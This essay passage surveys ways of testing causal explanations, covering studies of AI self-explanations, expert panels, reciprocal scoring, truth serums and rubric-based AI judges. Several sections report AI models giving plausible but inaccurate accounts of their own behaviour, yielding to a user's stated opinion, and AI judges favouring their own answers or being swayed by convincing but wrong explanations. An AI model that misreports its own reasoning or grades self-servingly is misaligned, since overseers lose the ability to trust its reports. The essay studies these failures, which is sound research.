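From each investigation, the researchers took up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. The investigator had thought the false claims promising enough to test, so they are close to the plausible but false causal claims we are looking for. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversations and judged the claims without seeing the reruns. For Gemma, it correctly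 judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones, so it accepted roughly a quarter of the false claims. These figures exclude vague and confounded claims, and performance was a few points lower with them included.

Explanations often made the judges' predictions worse. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a streamer called xqc, whom nobody had mentioned. The cause was a stray default setting, and changing it eliminated the behaviour. But a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words kept producing phrases about famous streamers, which seemed to explain the choice, and the judge lowered its probability that the default setting was responsible from 56% to 32%. Overall, none of the three tools that read the models' internal activity improved the judges' predictions.

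A model's account of itself can be just as misleading. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* 30 times out of 30 when the show was at the top of the list, but only 4 times when it was at the bottom. Its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. That explanation is plausible and contains no invented facts, so a reader without the repeated runs would have little reason to doubt it.

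The clearest result comes from 300 cases in which Qwen3-8B judged whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly, after the user had offered an opinion. The opinion had swayed the verdict in half of the cases and made little difference in the other half. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 two questions about these cases.

| Question | Opus's answer | Opinion had mattered | Opinion had not mattered |
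|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this verdict? | Because of the user's opinion | 100% | 100% |
| Would the verdict change without the opinion? | Yes | 67% | 12% |

When asked to explain the verdict, Opus gave the same plausible explanation every time and was wrong in half the cases. That error rate reflects the design of the test, and such explanations may fail less often in ordinary use. When asked to predict the rerun, Opus distinguished the two kinds of case fairly well. People who want to know why a market fell might therefore do better to ask an AI system how likely the fall would have been without the supposed cause, though they still couldn't check the answer.

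The researchers also used reruns to grade explanations. They gave a second model, the judge, the first model's explanation of its own behaviour and measured whether this helped the judge predict what would happen after an edit. Explanations from untrained models didn't help. After the models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped weak judges but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. This method passes our test better than the others so far, since an explanation that leads judges to the wrong prediction gets a lower score however well it reads.

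### Whether the skill carries over to history

In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked on FOCUS, describes its goal as learning from history and gives the example of Hitler being born a girl. Going from simulated games of Civilization to real history is a large step. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players follow programmed routines. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against them may not transfer to adaptive, human-like opponents. On 5 November, investors were guessing what other investors would do, and some had probably read that morning's explanations before deciding whether to sell. The game's report also lists most of the quantities that matter, but nobody has such a list for a stock market.

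The changes are also unusually isolated. Editing a Freeciv save file can add 500 gold and leave everything else the same. A Republican victory in the midterms, however, would have needed a cause, such as lower interest rates, that could also have moved share prices. Practice with edited save files doesn't teach anyone how to account for such a cause.

Some evidence suggests that skill at forecasting games is related to skill at forecasting real events. Across 30 models, rankings on ForecastBench-Sim's ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world forecasting. The correlation was 0.63 for turn 90 but only 0.17 for turn 210, which could easily be chance. The game scores were about as closely related to a general index of AI capability (0.48), so perhaps better models are just better at most things. None of these figures covers the questions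 about republics and gold. The superforecasters' success in FOCUS suggests that skill at real forecasting helps in games, but we need evidence that skill in games helps with real forecasting.

Researchers can't directly measure how well training transfers to history, because they don't have the correct answers to check the explanations against. They can measure smaller transfers by training a system in one kind of world and testing it in another. Karvonen and colleagues did this on a small scale. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in all 300 Reddit cases that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. After training on different questions about its own behaviour, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false. That improvement is impressive, but both tasks were about how a language model responds to changes in a prompt. Researchers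 could run a similar test by training a system on Freeciv and testing it on a simulated epidemic, where the rules are different but the answers are still known.

A bad result in a game isn't conclusive either. When Lee and colleagues tried 24 questions on ten members of the public, the group's average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, but the participants may not have known the game. AI systems, by contrast, have presumably read a great deal about 1914. But their reading includes popular explanations of events, which for twenty years would have included the mistaken story about Khrushchev and Kennedy. A new Freeciv game has no established explanation for a system to repeat, so in this respect it tests reasoning more fairly.

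Simulating the event itself would not get around the transfer problem, because a simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, and the two explanations of the crash disagree about those assumptions. A programmer could build an artificial stock market, hold an artificial election, and run 5 November a thousand times with each election result. But the programmer would first have to decide how strongly investors react to elections and how many of them were about to sell anyway. If the program makes investors sensitive to politics, the simulated crash will depend on the vote, and if it makes them nervous about debt, shares will fall whoever wins.

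## Panels of human experts

Experts who have studied real markets are the obvious people to ask how investors react to elections. A tester could skip the simulation and have them grade the explanations directly.

Suppose a tester has collected twenty explanations of the crash of 5 November, some by AI systems and some by journalists. The tester removes the names, puts every text into the same format and sends them in random order to five financial economists. Blind reading keeps the economists from marking a text down because a machine wrote it. They work alone so that the most confident one can't decide for everybody. Each fills in a scoring sheet, which might include questions about whether the facts are right, what the text assumes would have happened without the vote, which rival causes it leaves out, and how likely its main claim is to be true.

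The tester then measures how far the graders agree. Raw agreement flatters a panel, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A high kappa means that the graders read the texts in the same way, but they may still have read them incorrectly. A small calculation shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ.

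### Five graders and one attractive story

Suppose half of the explanations are true, and each of five graders judges 70% of them correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly three of them are right about a given explanation is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%. The chance is 36% for exactly four and 17% for all five. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time, and with 25 such graders it would be right about 98%.

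Now suppose the graders all fall for the same attractive stories. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority vote is also right 70% of the time.

| Panel of five | How often two graders agree | Kappa | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 58% | 0.16 | 84% |
| Shared mistakes | 100% | 1.00 | 70% |

A tester who chose between these panels by their agreement would pick the worse one. (Judges who vote on a debate between AI systems face the same arithmetic.)

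For convincing but wrong explanations, even the 70% figure may be too high. If a false explanation fools each grader 60% of the time, a majority of five independent graders will reject it only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only about 15%. The larger panel does worse because each grader is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding graders helps only when the reverse is true.

Readers can't tell from the grades alone which situation a panel is in. Five economists who went to similar universities and read the same newspapers on 6 November are also unlikely to judge independently.

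### Judging with the ending known

Everyone on the panel knows that the Nasdaq fell, which can distort their judgments of how likely the fall was beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, fully describes the best-known experiments on this hindsight bias, which date from 1975.

Fischhoff gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence stating how the war ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, using the information in the passage.

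| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several experiments with four events. The stated ending looked more probable in every one, by 10.8 points on average. The stated ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had won.

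Some of this could be sensible, since an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore told a second set of students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the stated ending 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. A third set guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure differed reliably from the original 10.8, so the students could hardly ignore the ending even when they tried.

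FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The two failures, from 2024 and 2025, also examined symptoms of depression. Fischhoff's participants were students reading about events they had never heard of. Specialists might resist the effect better, or they might think of more reasons why the outcome had to happen.

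For a panel on the crash, hindsight bias probably favours the explanation that the market was about to fall anyway, because a grader who feels that the fall was coming will find it hard to imagine that Thursday without it. A tester could hide the outcome of an obscure event from graders, as Fischhoff did, but historians already know how the crisis of July 1914 ended.

### What the Soviet specialists remembered

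People also misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. When the same people later tried to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Philip Tetlock, who helped to devise the six criteria for historical counterfactuals, saw something similar among experts in the 1980s. According to *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, liberals feared that President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought that the West could contain the Soviet system but never change 
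it. Neither group expected Gorbachev's reforms, yet afterwards nearly everybody felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform. This causal claim about a single case implies that the Soviet Union would not have reformed if America had been gentler.

Tetlock later studied how specialists judge such claims. In work published in 1999, he asked experts on the Soviet Union to assess counterfactuals about its history, including one in which the Communist Party removes Stalin early and the country develops a milder form of communism. Liberals found this much more plausible than conservatives did, who tended to think the system would have produced another Stalin. He also asked specialists to imagine that researchers had found documents in the Kremlin archives bearing on such a question, and varied which side the documents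 supported. The specialists found more fault with the research when it contradicted their views, even though the described methods were the same.

Theories had a similar effect. In 2001 Tetlock and Lebow reported that experts who believed in general laws of international politics, such as the balance of power, were more reluctant to accept that famous crises could easily have ended differently. (Experts' probabilities for the possible endings also don't always add up to 100%, a flaw that a tester can detect without knowing the right answer.)

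These studies show that a panel's verdict can depend on whom the tester invites, and that a panel of like-minded people would agree closely. They don't show which experts were wrong, and perhaps the Soviet system would have produced another Stalin. Mixing liberals and conservatives guards against a one-sided verdict, but averaging their grades gives the right answer only if the truth lies between them.

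A tester could also adapt the experiment with the archives. Half of the panel would read an explanation that blames the vote for the crash, and the other half would read one that uses evidence of the same quality to argue that the vote didn't cause it. If the graders praise the evidence in one version and criticize it harshly in the other, their grades mostly reflect what they already believed.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

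To find out whether hard data leads experts to agree, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave identical survey data from many countries to 161 researchers in 73 teams. All the teams tested the same hypothesis, that more immigration reduces public support for government social policies.

In the 73 analyses that Breznau and colleagues report, the estimated effects ranged from large and negative to large and positive. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, such as how it measured immigration, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. A reader who saw only one of the analyses would not have known how widely the results varied.

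Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data contained two kinds of immigration measure and six measures of support for policies ranging from pensions to housing. One team might have examined whether a growing inflow of immigrants reduces support for pensions, and another whether a large immigrant population reduces support for public housing. Their results could differ and both be correct. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it.

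Engzell's point seems correct, and it also applies to panels. Economists who imagine the Democratic victory that didn't happen in different ways may grade an explanation differently, even if they agree about how markets work. The scoring sheet should specify the counterfactual to remove at least this kind of disagreement.

It is less clear whether the teams' politics influenced their results. The organisers had recorded the researchers' views on immigration policy before the work began. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analysed 158 of the researchers, in 71 teams. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had better effects on public support than teams that opposed it did. In City Journal, Borjas and Breznau describe the average influence as small, with the extremes standing out.

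But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, a reanalysis, finds that the association depends on a coding error, and that data from four of the teams contradict it. A commentary titled *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* suggests that the experiment may have shown no detectable bias. The 2026 result therefore adds little to Tetlock's evidence. The wide spread of estimates doesn't depend on that result, though, and if politics doesn't explain the spread, choosing a politically balanced panel won't remove it.

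The problem extends beyond questions about immigration. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data in the same way, and their choices affected their conclusions.

*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from 38 analyses of brain activity measured with near-infrared light. For one dataset, at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses. Their answers followed the existing literature where it was firm. Where it was weaker or inconsistent, they agreed less and mostly rejected hypotheses that the organisers had expected to hold. Well-established effects may be easier to detect. Researchers who know what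 they should find may also keep working until they find it, in which case the agreement comes from the literature as much as from the data.

All these teams at least had data on many people or many measurements. A panel on the crash would have one Thursday.

### What specialists notice

Experts are still useful. These problems mostly affect the last box on the scoring sheet, the probability that the causal claim is true. Experts have a clearer advantage on the other boxes.

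Experts can catch factual errors that a general reader would miss. Someone who follows the market would remember that shares rose on the Wednesday after the vote, and would want an explanation of the delay. A historian of imperial Germany would know that the Reichstag would never have paid for Ferguson's larger army. Lebow and Stein went further in their work on the Cuban missile crisis by looking for evidence that nobody had yet produced.

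Specialists can also name rival causes that an explanation leaves out. An account that blames the vote may be accurate but omit the firms that had borrowed heavily at rising interest rates. A credit analyst would probably notice the omission, even if a reader who had never heard of that cause would not. Specialists can judge methods too. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, an earlier version of Borjas and Breznau's study, reports that other researchers in the experiment gave lower scores to the methods of teams with strong views for or against immigration. Given the later reanalysis, one shouldn't rely much on the link with politics, but researchers can evidently assess a design without being told which answer is correct.

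The economists' modest scores on EconCausal suggested that knowing a field is a different skill from predicting effects within it. So a panel may be more useful if the tester collects its objections instead of its average grade. Somebody can check an objection, for example by looking up a date or testing whether indebted firms fell further than others. One economist who reports a real error should outweigh four who liked the text.

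### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Experts who grade explanations also have little to lose by being wrong, because nobody will ever prove it. Fischhoff makes this point about the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Someone may claim it was 7% or 98.6%, and because no war occurred, the only estimate we can refute is 100%.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to restore some accountability. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The payment doesn't depend on the true answer, so the organiser can ask about things that nobody will ever observe.

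Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other should encourage honest work if each expects the others to look for the truth. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. They could also all do a quick search and say 100 million. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, and everyone believes that careful researchers will arrive at the same number, though nobody knows in advance what it is. Then Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the research too.

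Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster who reports f gets

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − the cost of effort,

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The best report is a weighted average:

f = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π).

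If everyone's information is noisy but unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate of the truth is also their best guess about the others. The two parts of the average are then the same number, so the forecaster reports it honestly.

Two studies used the method with online participants and experts. The first recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

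| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

These are medians on a scale where zero is the control group's average error and lower is better. On the main measure, paying people to match the superforecasters worked as well as paying them for accuracy. On the second measure, which used the forecasters' full range of possible values, it worked slightly worse than paying for accuracy, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

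The result is impressive, but these questions suited the method. Participants had a link to past data for each question, and the easiest way to guess a superforecaster's answer about the temperature in Sydney is to look up the usual temperature there. The easiest way to guess what other experts will say about the crash, however, may be to read the newspapers.

### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

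The second study used questions that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then made the same estimate for thirteen hypothetical scenarios. In eleven of them, the government immediately adopted a single policy, such as a mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order or a $20 billion prize for a vaccine. In the other two, it adopted several policies at once.

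The researchers asked forecasters to suppose that a mask mandate was imposed at once, with everything else unchanged, so the question was about do(X). If they had only asked how many people would die *if* there was a mandate, a forecaster might have reasoned that governments impose mandates when a pandemic is bad, and so given a higher number even while believing that masks save lives.

The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their combined forecasts implied that a bundle of masks, free mask distribution and a stay-at-home order would save over 40,000 lives that year. The stay-at-home order ranked as the best single policy and the vaccine prize as the worst.

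Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. The ranking is consistent with a European study that found limits on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures. It agrees less well with research on stay-at-home orders, because several studies found only weak evidence that they were effective, though the imagined order was stricter than most real American ones.

One part of the exercise, the forecasts of deaths, could later be checked. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the number was already close to 317,000 by the end of September. These errors don't refute the forecasters' ranking of the policies, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of a pandemic and still rank the policies correctly. They do show that people with excellent records can be far off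 even after two weeks of careful work.

*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises a sharper doubt that even a perfect match with the best published study would be very impressive, because forecasters who want to match each other would look for the best-known paper and report its results. The two teams never spoke to each other, but they could read the same things. As with our five graders, separating the teams stops them from copying each other but doesn't correct a mistake in a source they share.

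There is also some evidence that forecasters answered strategically. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

### When everyone expects the false story

In the model, a prize for matching the other team can lead forecasters to misreport what they believe. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to think there was only a 10% chance that the Nasdaq would have crashed without the vote, but expects the other team to say 90%. The expected squared distance from the other team's answer is 0.64 if the forecaster reports 10%, and zero if the forecaster reports 90%. A forecaster who cares only about the prize will therefore say 90%. One who cares equally about the prize and the truth will say 50%, which is neither the forecaster's own estimate nor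 the answer expected from the other team.

Karger and colleagues answer this concern by arguing that forecasters with strong records won't expect each other to be biased. That helps against cynicism, but an honest shared mistake is harder to prevent. If all the forecasters have read the same persuasive but false account, their information is no longer unbiased, and each will sincerely report that account and collect the prize.

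The method also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This remedy works for an obscure article but not for a closed archive. In 1975, a historian who had somehow seen the Soviet papers on Cuba would have known that Khrushchev feared an invasion, but also that fifty American experts had no way to find this out. The historian would still have been paid for answering that Khrushchev thought Kennedy was weak.

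Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want to extend the method from forecasts to explanations by having teams predict how insightful other teams will find each explanation. They call this kind of measure a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it also helps to predict things that can be checked. This caution is necessary because a forecaster who predicts how experts will rate an explanation is predicting how convincing it is, so a convincing but wrong explanation would score highly.

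### Surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, deals better with one version of this problem. Each member of the panel gives an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will give each possible answer. The answer then earns

log(actual share who gave it ÷ average share predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric one. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The rule therefore pays for answers that are more common than the panel expected, not for answers that are merely common. It encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Those who hold an opinion expect more company than everybody else expects them to have, so an honest answer has the best chance of being surprisingly common.

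Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to find correct answers that most people miss. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg predict that many others will get it wrong, so "no" turns out to be more popular than predicted.

Suppose 70% of a panel accept a false explanation of the crash and 30% give the true one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone predicts the same shares.

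| Predicted share for the false explanation | Score for the false explanation | Score for the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −0.19 | +0.69 |
| 60% | +0.15 | −0.29 |

In the first row, the panel expected the false story to be even more popular than it was, so the rule selects the minority's answer. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the majority's answer. In the second row, the false story was more popular than the panel expected, so the rule rewards it, and an expert who foresaw this would score higher by repeating the story than by telling the truth. The method works only if a minority know better and the panel foresees the popular mistake. Some people know the right answer to a question about a capital city because they have looked at a map, but nobody has observed what would have happened that Thursday without the vote.

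Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the truth serum makes people more honest in online surveys, but an honest panel can still be wrong.

Self-resolving markets use later opinion as the answer key. In a design that Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, traders state a probability one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. After every report there is some chance that the market closes. All but the last few traders then receive a payment that depends on the final forecast, q. Leaving aside a part that a trader can't influence, a report of p earns

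q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals q. The designers' reasoning is that the last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts, and so can draw on more information than anyone before. If everyone expects the others to be honest, honesty pays.

If everyone expects the final trader to believe a false story, the scoring doesn't reward honest forecasts. When the expected final forecast is 90%, a trader who reports 90% can expect a score of −0.33, while one who reports a well-founded 10% can expect a worse score of −2.08. The honest trader might still change some minds, but this design only lets them do so with a number, and a single forecast of 10% among many of 90% looks like a mistake.

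*Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a chain of markets on whether the American economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders today would bet on the price in a market five years from now, traders then would bet on the price in the next one, and so on until the traders of 2095 bet on the actual figures. Traders in each market have a reason to be accurate because the chain ends in something that statisticians can measure. A chain of markets on why the Nasdaq fell could have just as many steps, but its last traders would have only the opinions of earlier traders and any new documents that had turned up.

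## Rubrics and AI judges

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so many testers now use a language model as the judge. They write a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns a high or low mark on each. The model then grades each answer against the rubric, and it can grade thousands overnight.

AI judges that score with rubrics work reasonably well in fields where experts can check the marks. *LexRubric* (2026) compared an AI judge with three legal experts who scored the same answers to open-ended legal tasks using the same criteria. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79% of the items, with a kappa of 0.59. But lawyers can look up whether an answer cites the right statute, and we need to know what a rubric measures when no such check is possible.

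### How WhatIfBench marks an answer

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open what-if questions collected from places such as Quora and an alternate-history forum. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 are about both. One question is what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. Such questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers grade the reasoning instead of the conclusion.

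Each answer gets two scores. For the first, GPT-5.4 splits the answer into separate claims and draws arrows to show which claim is supposed to lead to which. It then decides, yes or no, whether the answer supports each causal link. The link score is the percentage of links that pass. For the second, GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale of 0 to 100.

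The paper prints one answer about the women pilots in full. The answer reads well, and it argues that the military effect would have been modest and the social effect much larger. The judge gave it 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, for a criteria score of 50. It got the 3 because it didn't explain what earlier change could have persuaded the United States to let women fight. If, for example, six of its ten causal links had passed, its link score would have been 60 and its final score 55.

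| Model | Science: links | Science: criteria | History and society: links | History and society: criteria | Final score (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 64.0 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 52.0 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 55.8 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 52.26 |
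| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 52.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 51.99 |

Every model did worse on history and society than on science, especially on the links. On the mixed questions, GPT-5.5 scored about 65 on both measures.

Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in answers with a final score below 60. The most common was a causal gap, where the answer names a consequence without the steps that would lead to it. Causal gaps occurred in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Premise drift, where the answer strays from the imagined world, often back towards the real one, affected 15% to 39% of weak answers, depending on the model. The researchers assigned these labels partly from the scores, so we would expect low-scoring answers to have many of them.

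### A false history with no gaps

For the link score, Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to answer "no" if a link is supported only by historical knowledge and not by the answer's own text. A false link therefore passes if the writer states it clearly, while a true one that the writer leaves the reader to infer fails.

Consider two invented answers to the question of what would have happened in 1962 if Khrushchev had thought Kennedy was tough.

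The first answer is, "Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba because he thought Kennedy was weak. If he had thought Kennedy was tough, he would have expected the American navy to stop the ships. He would therefore have kept the missiles at home, and there would have been no crisis."

The second answer is "Probably much the same. Khrushchev already overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He expected an American invasion of Cuba. He sent the missiles, and he hid them because he feared the navy."

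The first answer should score 100 because it marks all four of its causal links with words like "because" and "therefore". The second has one explicit link, between fearing the navy and hiding the missiles. If GPT-5.4 also draws an arrow from the expected invasion to the sending of the missiles, the judge should reject it because the text only puts those two sentences next to each other, and the answer would score 50. Yet the first answer relies on the story that Soviet evidence later discredited, while the second follows that evidence.

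The criteria score offers some protection, because the judge is not allowed to give an average above 6 out of 10 to an answer with a major factual error. But the judge is given only the question, the criteria and the answer, so it has to recognise the error from what it learned in training. A judge trained on the books available in 1975 would have found nothing wrong with the first answer. The person writing the criteria might even have awarded marks for explaining how Kennedy's weakness tempted Khrushchev.

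Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their system is not a "gold-standard causal truth oracle". One of their side experiments suggests how much the link score depends on presentation. When they gave GPT-5.5 a prompting method designed for counterfactual questions, which presumably added no historical information, its link score rose from 57 to 68 on history and society but fell from 73 to 64 on science.

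Cruder tricks do little to raise the scores. Answers that only restated the question scored about 6 out of 100, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its final score by less than one point.

The automatic scores also match human ratings fairly well. Human checkers approved 89–92% of the links GPT-5.4 drew. People's final scores had a correlation of 0.94 with each other and 0.83 with the automatic scores. Correlations were lower for ranking answers by the criteria, at 0.89 between people and 0.73 between people and the AI judge. But the people were rating the same qualities as the judge, so the agreement shows only that GPT-5.4 applies the scoring rules much as a person would. A person who applied those rules to the two answers about Khrushchev would also prefer the links in the false one.

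### Judges that prefer their own answers

The judge and the top-ranked model were both GPT models, so the judge may have favoured its own family. Such favouritism is well documented. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for it with criteria a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a given test. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

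AI judges can favour their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and telling the judges which model had written each answer weakened it slightly.

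For WhatIfBench, the suspicion seems to be wrong. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 mark all the answers again, and the ranking stayed the same. GPT-5.5 scored 65.06 with the Claude judge and 64.62 with the GPT judge, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.90 with the Claude judge and 59.11 with the GPT judge. Each judge gave the model from its own family a slightly lower score than the other judge did.

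Two judges can still favor the same kind of writing. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. As with human panels, a vote can't correct an error that all the judges share. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the wording of rubrics without consulting human ratings made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

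### Explanations that change the verdict

In an October 2026 experiment, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested how plausible explanations affect 14 AI judges that can read both images and text (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*). Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

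| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| A plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |
| Vacuous text | 54.5% | 74.9% |
| An explanation of something else | 25.5% | 46.0% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both wrong and correct answers, with no clear change in how well they told the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the extra acceptances. If half the answers were right, a judge's acceptance of one with a plain explanation would raise its chance of being right to only 55%. That is no better than the figure for human listeners convinced by an AI adviser.

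The researchers tried 41 techniques, from flattery to threats, and those with more persuasive rhetoric didn't mislead the judges more. An ordinary explanation of why the answer was right misled them just as much.

The last two rows of the table are controls. The vacuous text referred to careful examination and key visual elements but nothing specific, and it made judges slightly less likely to accept an answer. The mismatched explanations came from other questions in the same field, and they made judges reject far more answers, including correct ones. So the judges read the explanations and noticed when one didn't fit. They seem to have rewarded a good fit between explanation and answer, which a convincing but wrong explanation also has.

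Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although Luna did slightly worse with explanations on a second set of images. Explanations misled the smaller open models most. Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, helped on average but not for every model. Asking five of the judges to consider correctness, visual evidence and the quality of the explanation together, much as they would with a rubric, reduced the damage from 12.8 points to 8.3.

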